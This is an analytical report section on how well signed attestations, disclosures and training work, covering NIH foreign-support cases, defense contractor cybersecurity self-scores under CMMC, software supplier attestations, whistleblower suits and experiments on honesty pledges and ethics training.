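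For *Opportunities Exist To Strengthen NIH Grantees' Oversight* (2022), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) surveyed 617 NIH grantees, including universities and research institutes, around the end of 2020. It found that 69% did not require researchers to disclose every kind of foreign interest or support that the rules covered. Almost half left out at least one of three categories: talent programs, foreign appointments, and free resources such as laboratory space. Some of the scientists who did not disclose a talent program may have worked for an employer that never asked about one.

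About a fifth of the institutions relied only on what researchers disclosed. Only 38% compared disclosed support with outside sources such as web searches or journal articles. Half of NIH's cases came from this kind of comparison. In the previous two years, 18% of the institutions had found at least one researcher who had failed to disclose foreign support. The true share was probably higher, since institutions that don't check disclosures rarely find omissions.

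### False statements in court

Only three of NIH's 273 cases led to convictions, those of Charles Lieber at Harvard, Xiao-Jiang Li at Emory and Song-Guo Zheng at Ohio State. Zheng went to prison for lying on grant applications.

Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had joined China's Thousand Talents Plan through a university in Wuhan. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of false statements and tax offenses. He had misled Defense Department investigators who asked him about the program by name in 2018, and he later caused Harvard to give false answers to NIH's questions. A false answer to such a direct question is harder to explain as a misreading than an omission on a routine form. He received a light sentence of two days in jail, which he had already served, six months of home confinement and a fine.

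Anming Hu's case shows how hard it can be to build a prosecution on disclosure paperwork. Prosecutors accused Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law could not fund joint work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count, finding too little evidence that he intended to deceive NASA.

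The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, began when a visiting scholar, angry about credit for a paper, demanded $300,000 from him and then reported him to the FBI as a spy. The FBI found no espionage, but it did find that Tao had been arranging a full-time professorship at Fuzhou University without telling Kansas. In September 2018 he left the disclosures section of Kansas's yearly form blank and certified that the form was true, correct and complete.

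Prosecutors brought ten charges, but only one conviction remained by the time of his appeal, for the false statement on that form. The appeals court reversed it by two votes to one in 2024, in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*. Judge Moritz, writing for the majority, assumed that the statement was false but held that it was not material, because a statement is material only if it could influence an actual decision before the agency. NSF and the Department of Energy had already approved Tao's grants when he signed, and Kansas never applied for more money on his behalf. The form was also internal, and the university did not send it to funders.

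Prosecutors also argued that NSF relied on the university to manage conflicts of interest. But NSF's conflict policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had one. The Energy Department had no such policy. Judge Briscoe dissented, citing an earlier ruling that a statement can be material even if the official has already decided. Briscoe thought it was enough for materiality that both agencies were paying for Tao's research while he planned to spend his time elsewhere.

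The dissent's view is sensible, since any funder would want to know. Under the majority's rule, agencies at least know to collect the statement themselves while they still have a decision to make. The yearly talent-program certification comes close to this. Lead researchers submit it directly to NSF during the award, when NSF can still suspend the money, so materiality should be easier to prove. By the same logic, an AI researcher's false answer on an internal company form might not be a federal crime if it could not affect a pending agency decision.

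### Institutions that paid

Most civil cases have been against the employer. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $6.6 million in two settlements. According to HHS OIG, its researchers had not disclosed Chinese government grants, and the institute had not properly investigated what it knew about their affiliations. The Cleveland Clinic paid more than $7 million. Stanford agreed in 2023 to pay $1.9 million over foreign support missing from faculty grant proposals.

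Valdez and colleagues count 55 cases in which the government recovered money or reached an agreement to do so, for a total of $39.6 million. Justice Department actions settled six of them, worth $17.7 million. The government handled the other 49, worth $21.9 million, through administrative channels rather than in court.

Institutions, as the formal recipients of the grants, had to answer for their researchers' omissions, and 122 of the 273 scientists resigned or lost their jobs. This differs from the scapegoating that Krawiec described, because a university can't avoid repayment by producing the form its professor signed. But the settlements are small next to the $31 billion that NIH awarded in fiscal 2020. The threat of losing future grants probably gives a large university more reason to check disclosures than the settlements do.

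### Whether the training works

NSF accepts any course that covers cybersecurity, international collaboration, foreign interference and the rules on money, disclosure and conflicts. A condensed online module meets the requirements of all the main funders. Completion is easy to prove, and the University of Minnesota's *NIH Policy Updates* describes how the university confirms that everyone on a proposal has completed the training before certifying this to NIH. The signed certification is therefore good evidence that people took the course, but not that they disclosed everything afterwards.

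There appears to be no published study of whether research security training leads scientists to disclose more or behave differently. NIH describes its separate course on disclosure as "designed to reduce unintentional omissions" but gives no evidence that it does. NSF says its work with institutions has led to "increased awareness of the risks" but gives no figures.

Agencies began requiring training at different times, which would make a reasonable test possible. The Energy and Agriculture Departments required it before NSF did, according to a table by COGR, an association of research institutions. NSF's requirement took effect in December 2025 and NIH's in May 2026. NASA's followed in August, according to Marshall University's *NASA Research Security Training Requirement Effective August 5, 2026*. A researcher could compare disclosures with published papers at each agency before and after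 its requirement began. Scientists who apply to several agencies would blur the comparison, but it would still be useful.

Until someone does this, the case for training depends on how many researchers didn't understand the disclosure rules. In the 2022 report, 71% of institutions did not require training on disclosing foreign support, so a course could plausibly prevent many honest mistakes. It would have done little for Tao, who already understood the problem. He told one colleague that staying silent would "definitely be problematic if this thing were ever looked into", and told another that the job was in Germany.

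### Unclear rules and deterred scientists

Even the officials who run disclosure systems often misunderstand the rules. HHS OIG's *Most Institutions That Received NIH Funding Did Not Fully Understand...* (2025) reports how 886 institutions classified twelve hypothetical donations in early 2024. In one, a donor pledges $1 million a year for five years to a named scientist's research and asks for written updates. NIH counts this as support, which the institution must report, because the donor expects something in return, but it doesn't count gifts with no such expectation.

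Only 19% of the institutions recognized all eight donations they would have to report, and a quarter recognized none. Among the biggest recipients of NIH money, 10% recognized all eight, compared with 21% of the rest. The institutions answered voluntarily, so the percentages may not hold for all of NIH's grantees. But a scientist who asks the university's grants office has a fair chance of getting a wrong answer, and can then sign a false disclosure in good faith.

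The rules were even less settled when investigators began pursuing scientists. GAO reported in December 2020 that two of the five big research funders it reviewed had no agency-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The other three had policies that focused on financial interests and did not define non-financial ones, such as the second academic posts at the center of both the Hu and Tao cases.

Scientists of Chinese descent bore most of the consequences. About 74% of the scientists in NIH's 273 cases described themselves as Asian, and 89% of the cases concerned China. Valdez and colleagues attribute the high share of Asian scientists to China's recruiting efforts. That reasonably explains part of it, but the figures don't show whether officials examined other scientists' foreign ties as closely.

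There is fairly good evidence that fear spread well beyond the people under investigation. An advisory panel to the Department of Homeland Security concluded in June 2024 that the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022, had "a chilling effect on the research community". JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers 'Trusted Asians' Support But Cases, Questions Linger* quotes the finding, along with a critic who said that NIH's enforcement had driven away "scores of highly productive and talented scientists". Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent for a study published in 2023 and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States and 42% were afraid to conduct research.

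Worried people may have been more likely to answer such a survey, and those who felt unsafe did not necessarily give up projects. The survey also doesn't distinguish the effect of disclosure forms from that of the prosecutions or of general hostility toward China. Even so, NIH's case counts don't include scientists who decline lawful collaborations for fear that a mistake on a form might end their careers, so a funder that judges its rules only by violations will miss this harm.

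Officials have responded mainly by promising clearer rules, as Eric Lander, then the president's science adviser, did in *Clear Rules for Research Security and Researcher Responsibility* (2021). Guidance meant to align the agencies' policies followed in January 2022, and the agencies have since adopted common disclosure forms. The CHIPS Act forbids the agencies to discriminate by race or national origin in carrying out its requirements. It also generally protects conference talks, open scientific exchange and letters of recommendation for foreign students.

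The common forms answer part of the complaint, because a scientist who applies to both NIH and NSF no longer has to master two different forms, and an omission is harder to blame on the paperwork. But NIH's systems began rejecting applications without the common forms only on May 8, 2026, according to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*, more than five years after the White House ordered agencies to standardize. Common forms also don't settle what has to be reported. NIH agreed in 2025 to clarify which donations institutions must report, but HHS OIG lists that recommendation as still not carried out, with an update due on December 9, 2026.

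## Defence and software suppliers' statements about their cybersecurity

American defense contractors report their cybersecurity to the Pentagon as a single score. Their statements are easier to check than a scientist's disclosure form because an assessor can score the contractor against the same list of requirements and compare the two results. In one case that ended in a settlement, the scores differed by 246 points.

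### How a contractor scores itself

Contractors often hold government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. The government calls this "controlled unclassified information". Since 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The standard's 110 requirements cover matters such as staff training and two-factor login.

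A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203. The contractor files its score in a Pentagon database called the Supplier Performance Risk System. Unlike a yes-or-no certificate, a score lets a company admit that it has gaps. But a company that wants the Pentagon's business has a reason to score itself generously, and for about eight years the government largely relied on contractors' own reports.

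### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, or MORSE, is a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it filed a score of 104, which would mean it had missed at most about six of the 110 requirements. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. Since each missed requirement deducts at most five points, MORSE must have missed at least 51.

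MORSE did not correct the filed score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's report and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The company admitted all this when it settled in March 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that until January 2021, the month it filed the score of 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It is hard to see how anyone could have scored those systems accurately without one.

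The consultant reported the problem to MORSE, but an employee took it to the government. Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, sued MORSE and its chief executive in January 2023, as Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* recounts. His complaint alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. MORSE paid $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000.

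The facts MORSE admitted don't settle whether anyone there knew in January 2021 that its score of 104 was wrong. After the consultant's report in July 2022, the company could hardly claim not to know. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a lower outside assessment. The report therefore made MORSE's legal position worse, and another company might conclude that it is safer not to hire a consultant. The False Claims Act, under which Berich sued, partly removes that incentive because it prohibits reckless disregard of the truth.

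### A dispute at Georgia Tech

Universities that do military research have to meet the same standard. In July 2022 two cybersecurity officials at the Georgia Institute of Technology sued the university, claiming it had fabricated scores it sent to the Pentagon, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025). The government joined the suit in 2024 and alleged, among other things, that the university's Astrolavos Lab had failed to install, update or run anti-virus tools on its computers. The lab was doing sensitive cyber-defense research for the Pentagon at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025).

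Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025. The university admitted no liability and said the government had mischaracterized its commitment to cybersecurity, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025). The case is much weaker evidence than MORSE's because no court ruled on the allegations and the university conceded nothing. The payment was smaller than observers had expected and smaller than the $1.25 million Penn State paid in a similar case, which could mean that the government's case had weaknesses or that the contracts were small.

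### What auditors found at other contractors

Both cases reached the government because an employee complained, so they are weak evidence about the typical contractor. A 2019 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, was broader. The office picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million and tested the security controls at nine of them. Contractors were not consistently following the standard, according to FCW's *Defense contractors aren't securing sensitive information, watchdog finds* (2019).

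In a second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) examined ten universities and companies that did military research. CSIS reports that all ten violated the standard. Five had no automated controls on removable media such as USB drives. Four did not enforce multifactor login or strong passwords, and four left accounts open after long periods of inactivity. Two had not encrypted their workstations' hard drives. A competent administrator could have found most of these failings in an afternoon. The auditors attributed them to the Pentagon's contracting officers, who had not verified that contractors complied.

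By 2023 the inspector general had issued five such reports. The samples were small and not random, so the results don't show what share of all contractors fall short. The published counts are also of failed controls rather than false scores, and a university that left old accounts open may have honestly deducted the points from its score. Still, when all ten organizations in an audit fall short, a contractor's unchecked claim to meet all 110 requirements should carry very little weight.

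### Adding an outside assessor and a named official

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it announced in 2019 and simplified in 2024. The program added few new security requirements for most contractors. Its main purpose was to make them prove that they met the existing ones, in more or less depth depending on the information they handled:

| Level | Who it covers | Assessment under the original plan | What a contract may require during the 2026 suspension |
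|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors with non-public contract information | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Contractors with controlled unclassified information | Self-assessment at first; an outside assessor for many contracts from November 2026 | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Contractors on high-priority programs facing sophisticated attackers | Government assessors, from November 2027 | No Level 3 assessment |

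At Level 2, an outside assessor would read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. This is full independent verification, although the company pays the assessor. The certificate would generally last three years.

CMMC also requires a yearly affirmation, because a network can change a lot in three years. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that a senior official responsible for the company's compliance must affirm that compliance after the first assessment, after the company closes any remaining gaps, and every year after that. Subcontractors must do the same. The affirmations go into the same database as the scores.

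If a named MORSE executive had been required to make the affirmation every January from 2021, the third would have come due six months after the consultant's report. The executive would then have had to correct the score, refuse to sign, or sign a statement that the report in the company's files contradicted. The rule would have done less in January 2021, when an executive who mistakenly believed the score of 104 could have affirmed it in good faith.

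### The 2026 suspension

The first phase of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. On July 13, 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become widely required, the Pentagon suspended the rest of the rollout. Under the Pentagon chief information officer's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, program managers may not require an outside assessor, and contracting officers must remove that requirement from existing contracts. Self-assessments continue, as do some assessments by government staff.

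The Defense Department's official reasons for halting the CMMC Phase 2 requirements were cost and a shortage of assessors. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and only about 100 assessors were approved to do them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. CSIS reported 92 approved organizations and 633 individual assessors in late 2025, so Davies was probably counting organizations. Because certificates last three years, each organization would eventually have to complete more than 300 assessments a year. GAO had already warned that the department had not shown there would be enough assessors.

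The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment and affirmation would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor, while the Small Business Administration put the total as high as $594,000. CSIS explains that the Pentagon's figure excludes the cost of implementing the required security, because contractors with sensitive information should have done that years ago. A contractor whose high score was accurate should therefore pay close to the lower estimate. If many contractors face the higher one, many of them have not been meeting the standard. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests a similar reason for the Pentagon's halt to the program.

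That inference has limits. Some of the complaints come from companies that are new to defense work and never claimed to comply. Others come from small subcontractors whose customers demand Level 2 even though they don't currently handle sensitive information. Proving compliance also takes a lot of documentation, even for a company whose network is in good order.

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, says in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. But more than half of the over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors' support is unsurprising, since the pause saves them money. Davies has also said that the program should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, which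 is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for fixing the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Outside assessors would not have solved every problem. Shaw's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* describes a 2025 audit that found weaknesses in how the Pentagon authorized the assessment organizations. But the suspension returns the Pentagon to roughly the position its inspector general had criticized, with the yearly affirmation as the main addition. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments. The Pentagon could at least use the remaining government assessments to measure that accuracy, by choosing some contractors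 at random and publishing the difference between the score each had filed and the score the government assessors gave.

### The software suppliers' form

The government was less strict with its software suppliers. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, told agencies to get signed attestations from these suppliers. The White House approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Suppliers used the form to attest that they followed a set of secure practices when developing their software.

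The form produced no score that an agency could compare with an assessor's. A later order by President Biden would have made suppliers submit technical evidence with their attestations, which would have let officials check them. Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* explains that President Trump canceled that plan but initially left the form in place. The government later dropped the requirement for signed attestations as well.

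On January 23, 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, ended the requirement as well. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks. Agencies may still use the form, and may require suppliers by contract to list their software's components on request.

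"Unproven" is a reasonable description, because supporters of the form have not produced evidence that suppliers who signed it went on to sell safer software. Vought also offered no evidence that the form had failed, and agencies had used the common form for less than two years.

Accounts differ on whether the attestation form was burdensome. Nicholas Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under Biden, told Cybersecurity Dive that it takes about three hours. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, a software industry group, did not find the form "especially burdensome" and was more concerned that it covered only some of the recommended practices. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable, however, said that suppliers with many products and versions faced a lot of paperwork. Some agencies added their own questions to the common form. Others asked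 companies to vouch for products they had long since stopped supporting, which the companies could not honestly do.

James Lewis, a former government official, argued that suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security "was the real burden". If Lewis is right, that is a point in the form's favor, because worried suppliers are most likely to check before they sign. But suppliers had also complained that parts of the form were vague. A company can reasonably fear signing something it doesn't understand, and that fear leads to legal bills more than to better software.

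Leiserson defended the form mainly as making it "easier to bring a claim" against a supplier that broke its word. A signed statement gives the government a specific sentence to prove false. Claims against companies that sell to the government would usually come under the False Claims Act.

### Paying insiders to come forward

The False Claims Act gives employees a financial reason to expose their employer. According to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich, someone who knows of fraud against the government files a sealed complaint on the government's behalf. The government then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it recovers money, the whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of it. Berich received 18.5%.

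Whistleblower suits address a weakness in most signing regimes, where signatories have little reason to expect that a false statement will be discovered. The Pentagon can't inspect every contractor's network, but every contractor of any size employs somebody who knows roughly what condition its network is in. At MORSE and at Georgia Tech, that person was a member of the security staff. The government sent MORSE a subpoena about two months after Berich sued, although the company had by then had the consultant's report for half a year without acting on it.

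The threat is still modest. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSE's settlement as only the ninth since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021. The two largest were for $11 million each. Cases are also slow. Berich waited more than two years for a settlement, and the Georgia Tech officials more than three. An employee who sues and loses gets no reward and may have damaged their career.

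The Act also covers only false claims for government money. Legally, MORSE's offense was billing the Army and the Air Force for work under contracts whose security terms it knew it had not met. The low score helped show that those bills were false. If MORSE had made the same statements about its security to a private customer, that customer might have sued for breach of contract, but Berich could not have used the Act to collect a share. Likewise, an employee who knew that an AI company had broken a public promise to protect its model weights could not use the Act unless the company had also made that promise in order to get paid by the government.

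## Experiments on honesty pledges and compulsory training

Chief executives' certificates, British fitness certificates and contractors' yearly affirmations all came in alongside other rules, so it is hard to tell what effect signing had on its own. An experimenter can isolate that effect by asking only some people to sign and keeping everything else the same. The same method works for training courses if an employer is willing to withhold a course from some staff.

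### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known result of this kind did not hold up. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people cheat less if they sign a form's declaration of honesty before filling it in. They reasoned that people who sign at the end have already decided whether to lie. Governments took an interest because moving a signature box costs almost nothing.

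The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a much larger field experiment at a car insurance company. In the field experiment, 13,488 customers reported their odometer readings on a form that they signed at either the top or the bottom. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage because higher mileage can raise their premiums, so the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

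All five original researchers later joined two others to repeat the work. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) describe six experiments with 5,794 participants, who could cheat for money by misreporting dice rolls or the number of puzzles they had solved. Signing first made no difference in any of them. The last experiment repeated one of the original laboratory studies with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as the original, and again found no effect on how many people cheated or by how much.

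Kristal and colleagues also reexamined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, the average odometer reading was about 15,000 miles higher in one group than in the other. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap among so many customers, so they suspected that something had gone wrong with the assignment. In fact, somebody had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021, according to *Living #100*, a note by Mazar (2023), one of the paper's authors.

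The failed replications tested whether the signature's position matters, and Kristal and colleagues stress that they don't show signing is useless. Only one of the six experiments included people who signed nothing. There, signing at the end of the form, where most attestations put the signature, had no detectable effect compared with not signing. But the experiment split 444 people among six groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

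### Twenty-one pledges

A much larger experiment tested pledges that people make before they have a chance to lie. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) collected 98 suggestions from 44 researchers and chose 20 to compare with a plain declaration of honesty. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*.

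The participants were 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. They sorted numbers online for a small payment and then reported how much they had earned, knowing that a 35% "tax" on the reported amount would go to the Red Cross. The researchers had a record of the true earnings, so they could see who had underreported. One group of 953 people made no pledge. Everyone else saw one of the 21 pledges, some of which did much better than others:

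| What the pledge said | People who underreported | Share of tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| "I will provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, but "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Dishonest reports take money from the Red Cross | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| I swear upon my honor | 28.1% | 18.5% |
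| I am an honest person | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| I want to earn my fellow citizens' trust | 28.8% | 21.2% |

The main measure was the share of true earnings that people reported. The 21 pledges raised it by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and ten of the increases were statistically significant. Chance usually inflates the largest of many estimates, and correcting for this reduced the top figure to 7.4 points.

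The most successful pledge named the act it covered. Having people retype it raised the share they reported by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 when they only checked a box. Appeals to honor, character and trust did little. The researchers' forecasts of which pledges would do best were hardly better than guesses.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because none of the 20 special wordings was significantly better than the plain declaration after a correction for the number of comparisons. The study also didn't test the same words without a promise. People may obey the rule because they have read that misreporting is forbidden, in which case a clear notice would work as well as a signed pledge.

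The pledges reduced lying but were almost no help in identifying the liars. Of the 20,553 people who saw a pledge, about a quarter went on to underreport, and only 444 skipped the pledge, although they could do so without penalty. Even if all 444 had been liars, more than 90% of the liars would still have pledged. Honest participants were therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely as liars to pledge. An outsider could have trusted a group that made the best pledge more than a group that made none, because fewer of its members lied, but could not have used the pledge to tell which members lied.

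Other experiments mostly find a real but small effect. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a review of 124 earlier results with an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, which fell to as little as 0.14 after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successes. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an effect of 0.13 across several later studies, although the oath made people less honest in one of them. The effect appears larger in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, where a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%, but that drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

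### From a game to a workplace

The average participant in the tax game earned 49 pence, so reporting nothing saved about 17 pence. A manager who admits that a safety test didn't happen may risk a bonus, a product launch or a job. A pledge that stops some people from cheating for pennies might not stop a manager from lying when that much is at stake. Kristal and colleagues offered more, up to $42 in their last experiment, but they were testing the position of the signature.

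Participants in the game were also anonymous, unlike employees in a workplace, which could have made them more or less honest. No boss was pressing them to lie, and no colleague would have been angry if they told the truth. But they also had no reputation to protect and faced no penalty for a false report. A named officer who signs under threat of prosecution has reasons to be honest that the experiment left out. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to character and trust, which did badly in their study, might work better where other people can see what someone does.

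Participants also knew exactly what they had earned, because the screen had just shown them. The experiments therefore did not test whether signing leads people to check facts they don't know, as a chief executive would have to.

Participants made their pledge at most a few minutes before they reported their earnings, and those who pledged immediately before reporting were slightly more honest than those who pledged before the sorting task. Nobody knows how much of the effect would last until the following week, let alone until the next yearly signature. According to Zickfeld and colleagues, field trials of pledges against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have found mixed effects or no effect.

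### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since January 2015, the Netherlands has required bank employees to swear or promise, at a ceremony arranged by their employer, that they will do their work ethically and "make the customer's interests central". They also sign the oath and are personally accountable for keeping it.

*Swearing to be a good banker* (Loonen and Rutgers, 2017) points out that the Dutch government had no empirical study suggesting that the bankers' oath would work. Loonen and Rutgers asked 800 bankers about the oath and found that staff opposed it, knew little about it and had little faith in it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). These findings are discouraging, but they only show what bankers thought of the oath, and people can follow a rule they dislike.

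Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained actors posing as customers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each actor wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car but also had €12,000 in savings. According to a Dutch budgeting institute's calculator, the customer should keep €3,800 of those savings in reserve, and so could afford the car without a loan. Advisers couldn't legally earn commission on the loan, but selling one could still help them meet their targets.

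At a third of the branches, the actor first mentioned the oath and asked what it was for. At another third, the actor complained that their own bank cared more about profits than customers and asked how this bank protected customers' interests. At the rest, the actor brought up the car immediately.

| What the actor raised first | Advisers | Recommended the loan more strongly than savings |
|---|---|---|
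| Nothing | 67 | 46.3% |
| Customers' interests | 67 | 35.8% |
| The oath | 67 | 29.9% |

Every adviser was subject to the oath, yet 46.3% of those who got no reminder favored the loan. The reminder seems to have helped, since 29.9% of the advisers who got one favored the loan, a statistically significant drop. The study tests only the reminder. It had no comparison group of unsworn advisers, so it can't show whether even more would have favored the loan without the oath.

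Weitzel and Kirchler think that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to the customer's interests, since the other question had no significant effect. The evidence for this is thin. The two percentages correspond to 20 and 24 advisers, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem unusually well informed and likely to complain, which would make an adviser careful even if the oath meant nothing to them.

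Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch policy experts, including staff of the central bank and the market regulator, to predict them. The experts overestimated the effect of the reminders. Officials who design such rules may therefore be somewhat too hopeful about them, although the experts also overestimated how often advisers would push loans.

### Finishing a course and acting on it

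Staff who complete a required course may still fail to learn from it, to care about what it teaches or to behave differently. Employers and regulators tend to assume that courses such as research security training at American universities or conduct-rule training at British banks have had all three effects on the staff who complete them.

Training against phishing, in which emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, can improve knowledge for a while. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that people usually do better on security quizzes just after a course. The gain disappears within four or five months, and in one study it was gone after a month. Employees who volunteered for interviews also said that they liked the exercises and found them useful.

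Ho and colleagues used an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, to test whether training changed employees' conduct. Each month, the security team sent a fake phishing email to 19,789 employees and recorded who clicked.

All of these employees had to take a yearly security course that strongly emphasized phishing, and about 84% were up to date at any one time. Employees who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. If the course worked and its effect faded, people who had just finished it should have clicked less than people who had taken it many months earlier.

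This part of the trial was not randomized, because each person's course date depended mainly on when they had joined. Nearly everyone had presumably taken the course at some point, so the comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit from the first time. But a record of recent completion was almost useless for predicting whether an employee would click. A company can learn far more about whether its staff can resist phishing by sending them fake emails than by counting certificates.

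The hospital also tested a second kind of training, this time with random assignment. When employees clicked, the trained groups saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while a control group saw only an error message. Over the trial, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The effect was real but small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, whereas 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

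The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click than those who saw one and didn't finish, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished the static pages should then also have clicked less, and they didn't. That is reasonable, but the interactive exercises took more effort and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been especially careful.

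Ho and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which employees who got only an email warning of consequences for future failures did as well as employees who got training. If that holds more widely, much of the benefit of training comes from the reminder, and its content adds little.

Clicking on a bad link is a mistake most employees would rather not make. Training might work differently when people know the right thing to do but have a reason not to do it. The little direct evidence on this is not encouraging. Weitzel and Kirchler cite a 2018 study by Harms, who ran an ethics program at a Dutch bank and then sent in actors with much the same loan request. The program made no difference to the advice the actors received.

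### An exam that seems to have changed conduct

The best evidence on the other side comes from American investment advisers, many of whom qualify by passing the Series 66 exam. Until 2010, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, such as when an adviser may take possession of a client's money, and 20% covered technical matters, such as how investments work. In 2010 the split changed to half and half.

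*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer, in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The data cover nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020), an account of the same research for general readers. The misconduct on their records ranged from failing to explain a risk to forging a customer's signature.

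The change in the exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers and little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct in an earlier job. Sutherland concludes that rules and ethics material prepares people for later decisions if they learn it early. A course for long-serving staff with settled habits, or one meant to reform known offenders, might achieve much less.

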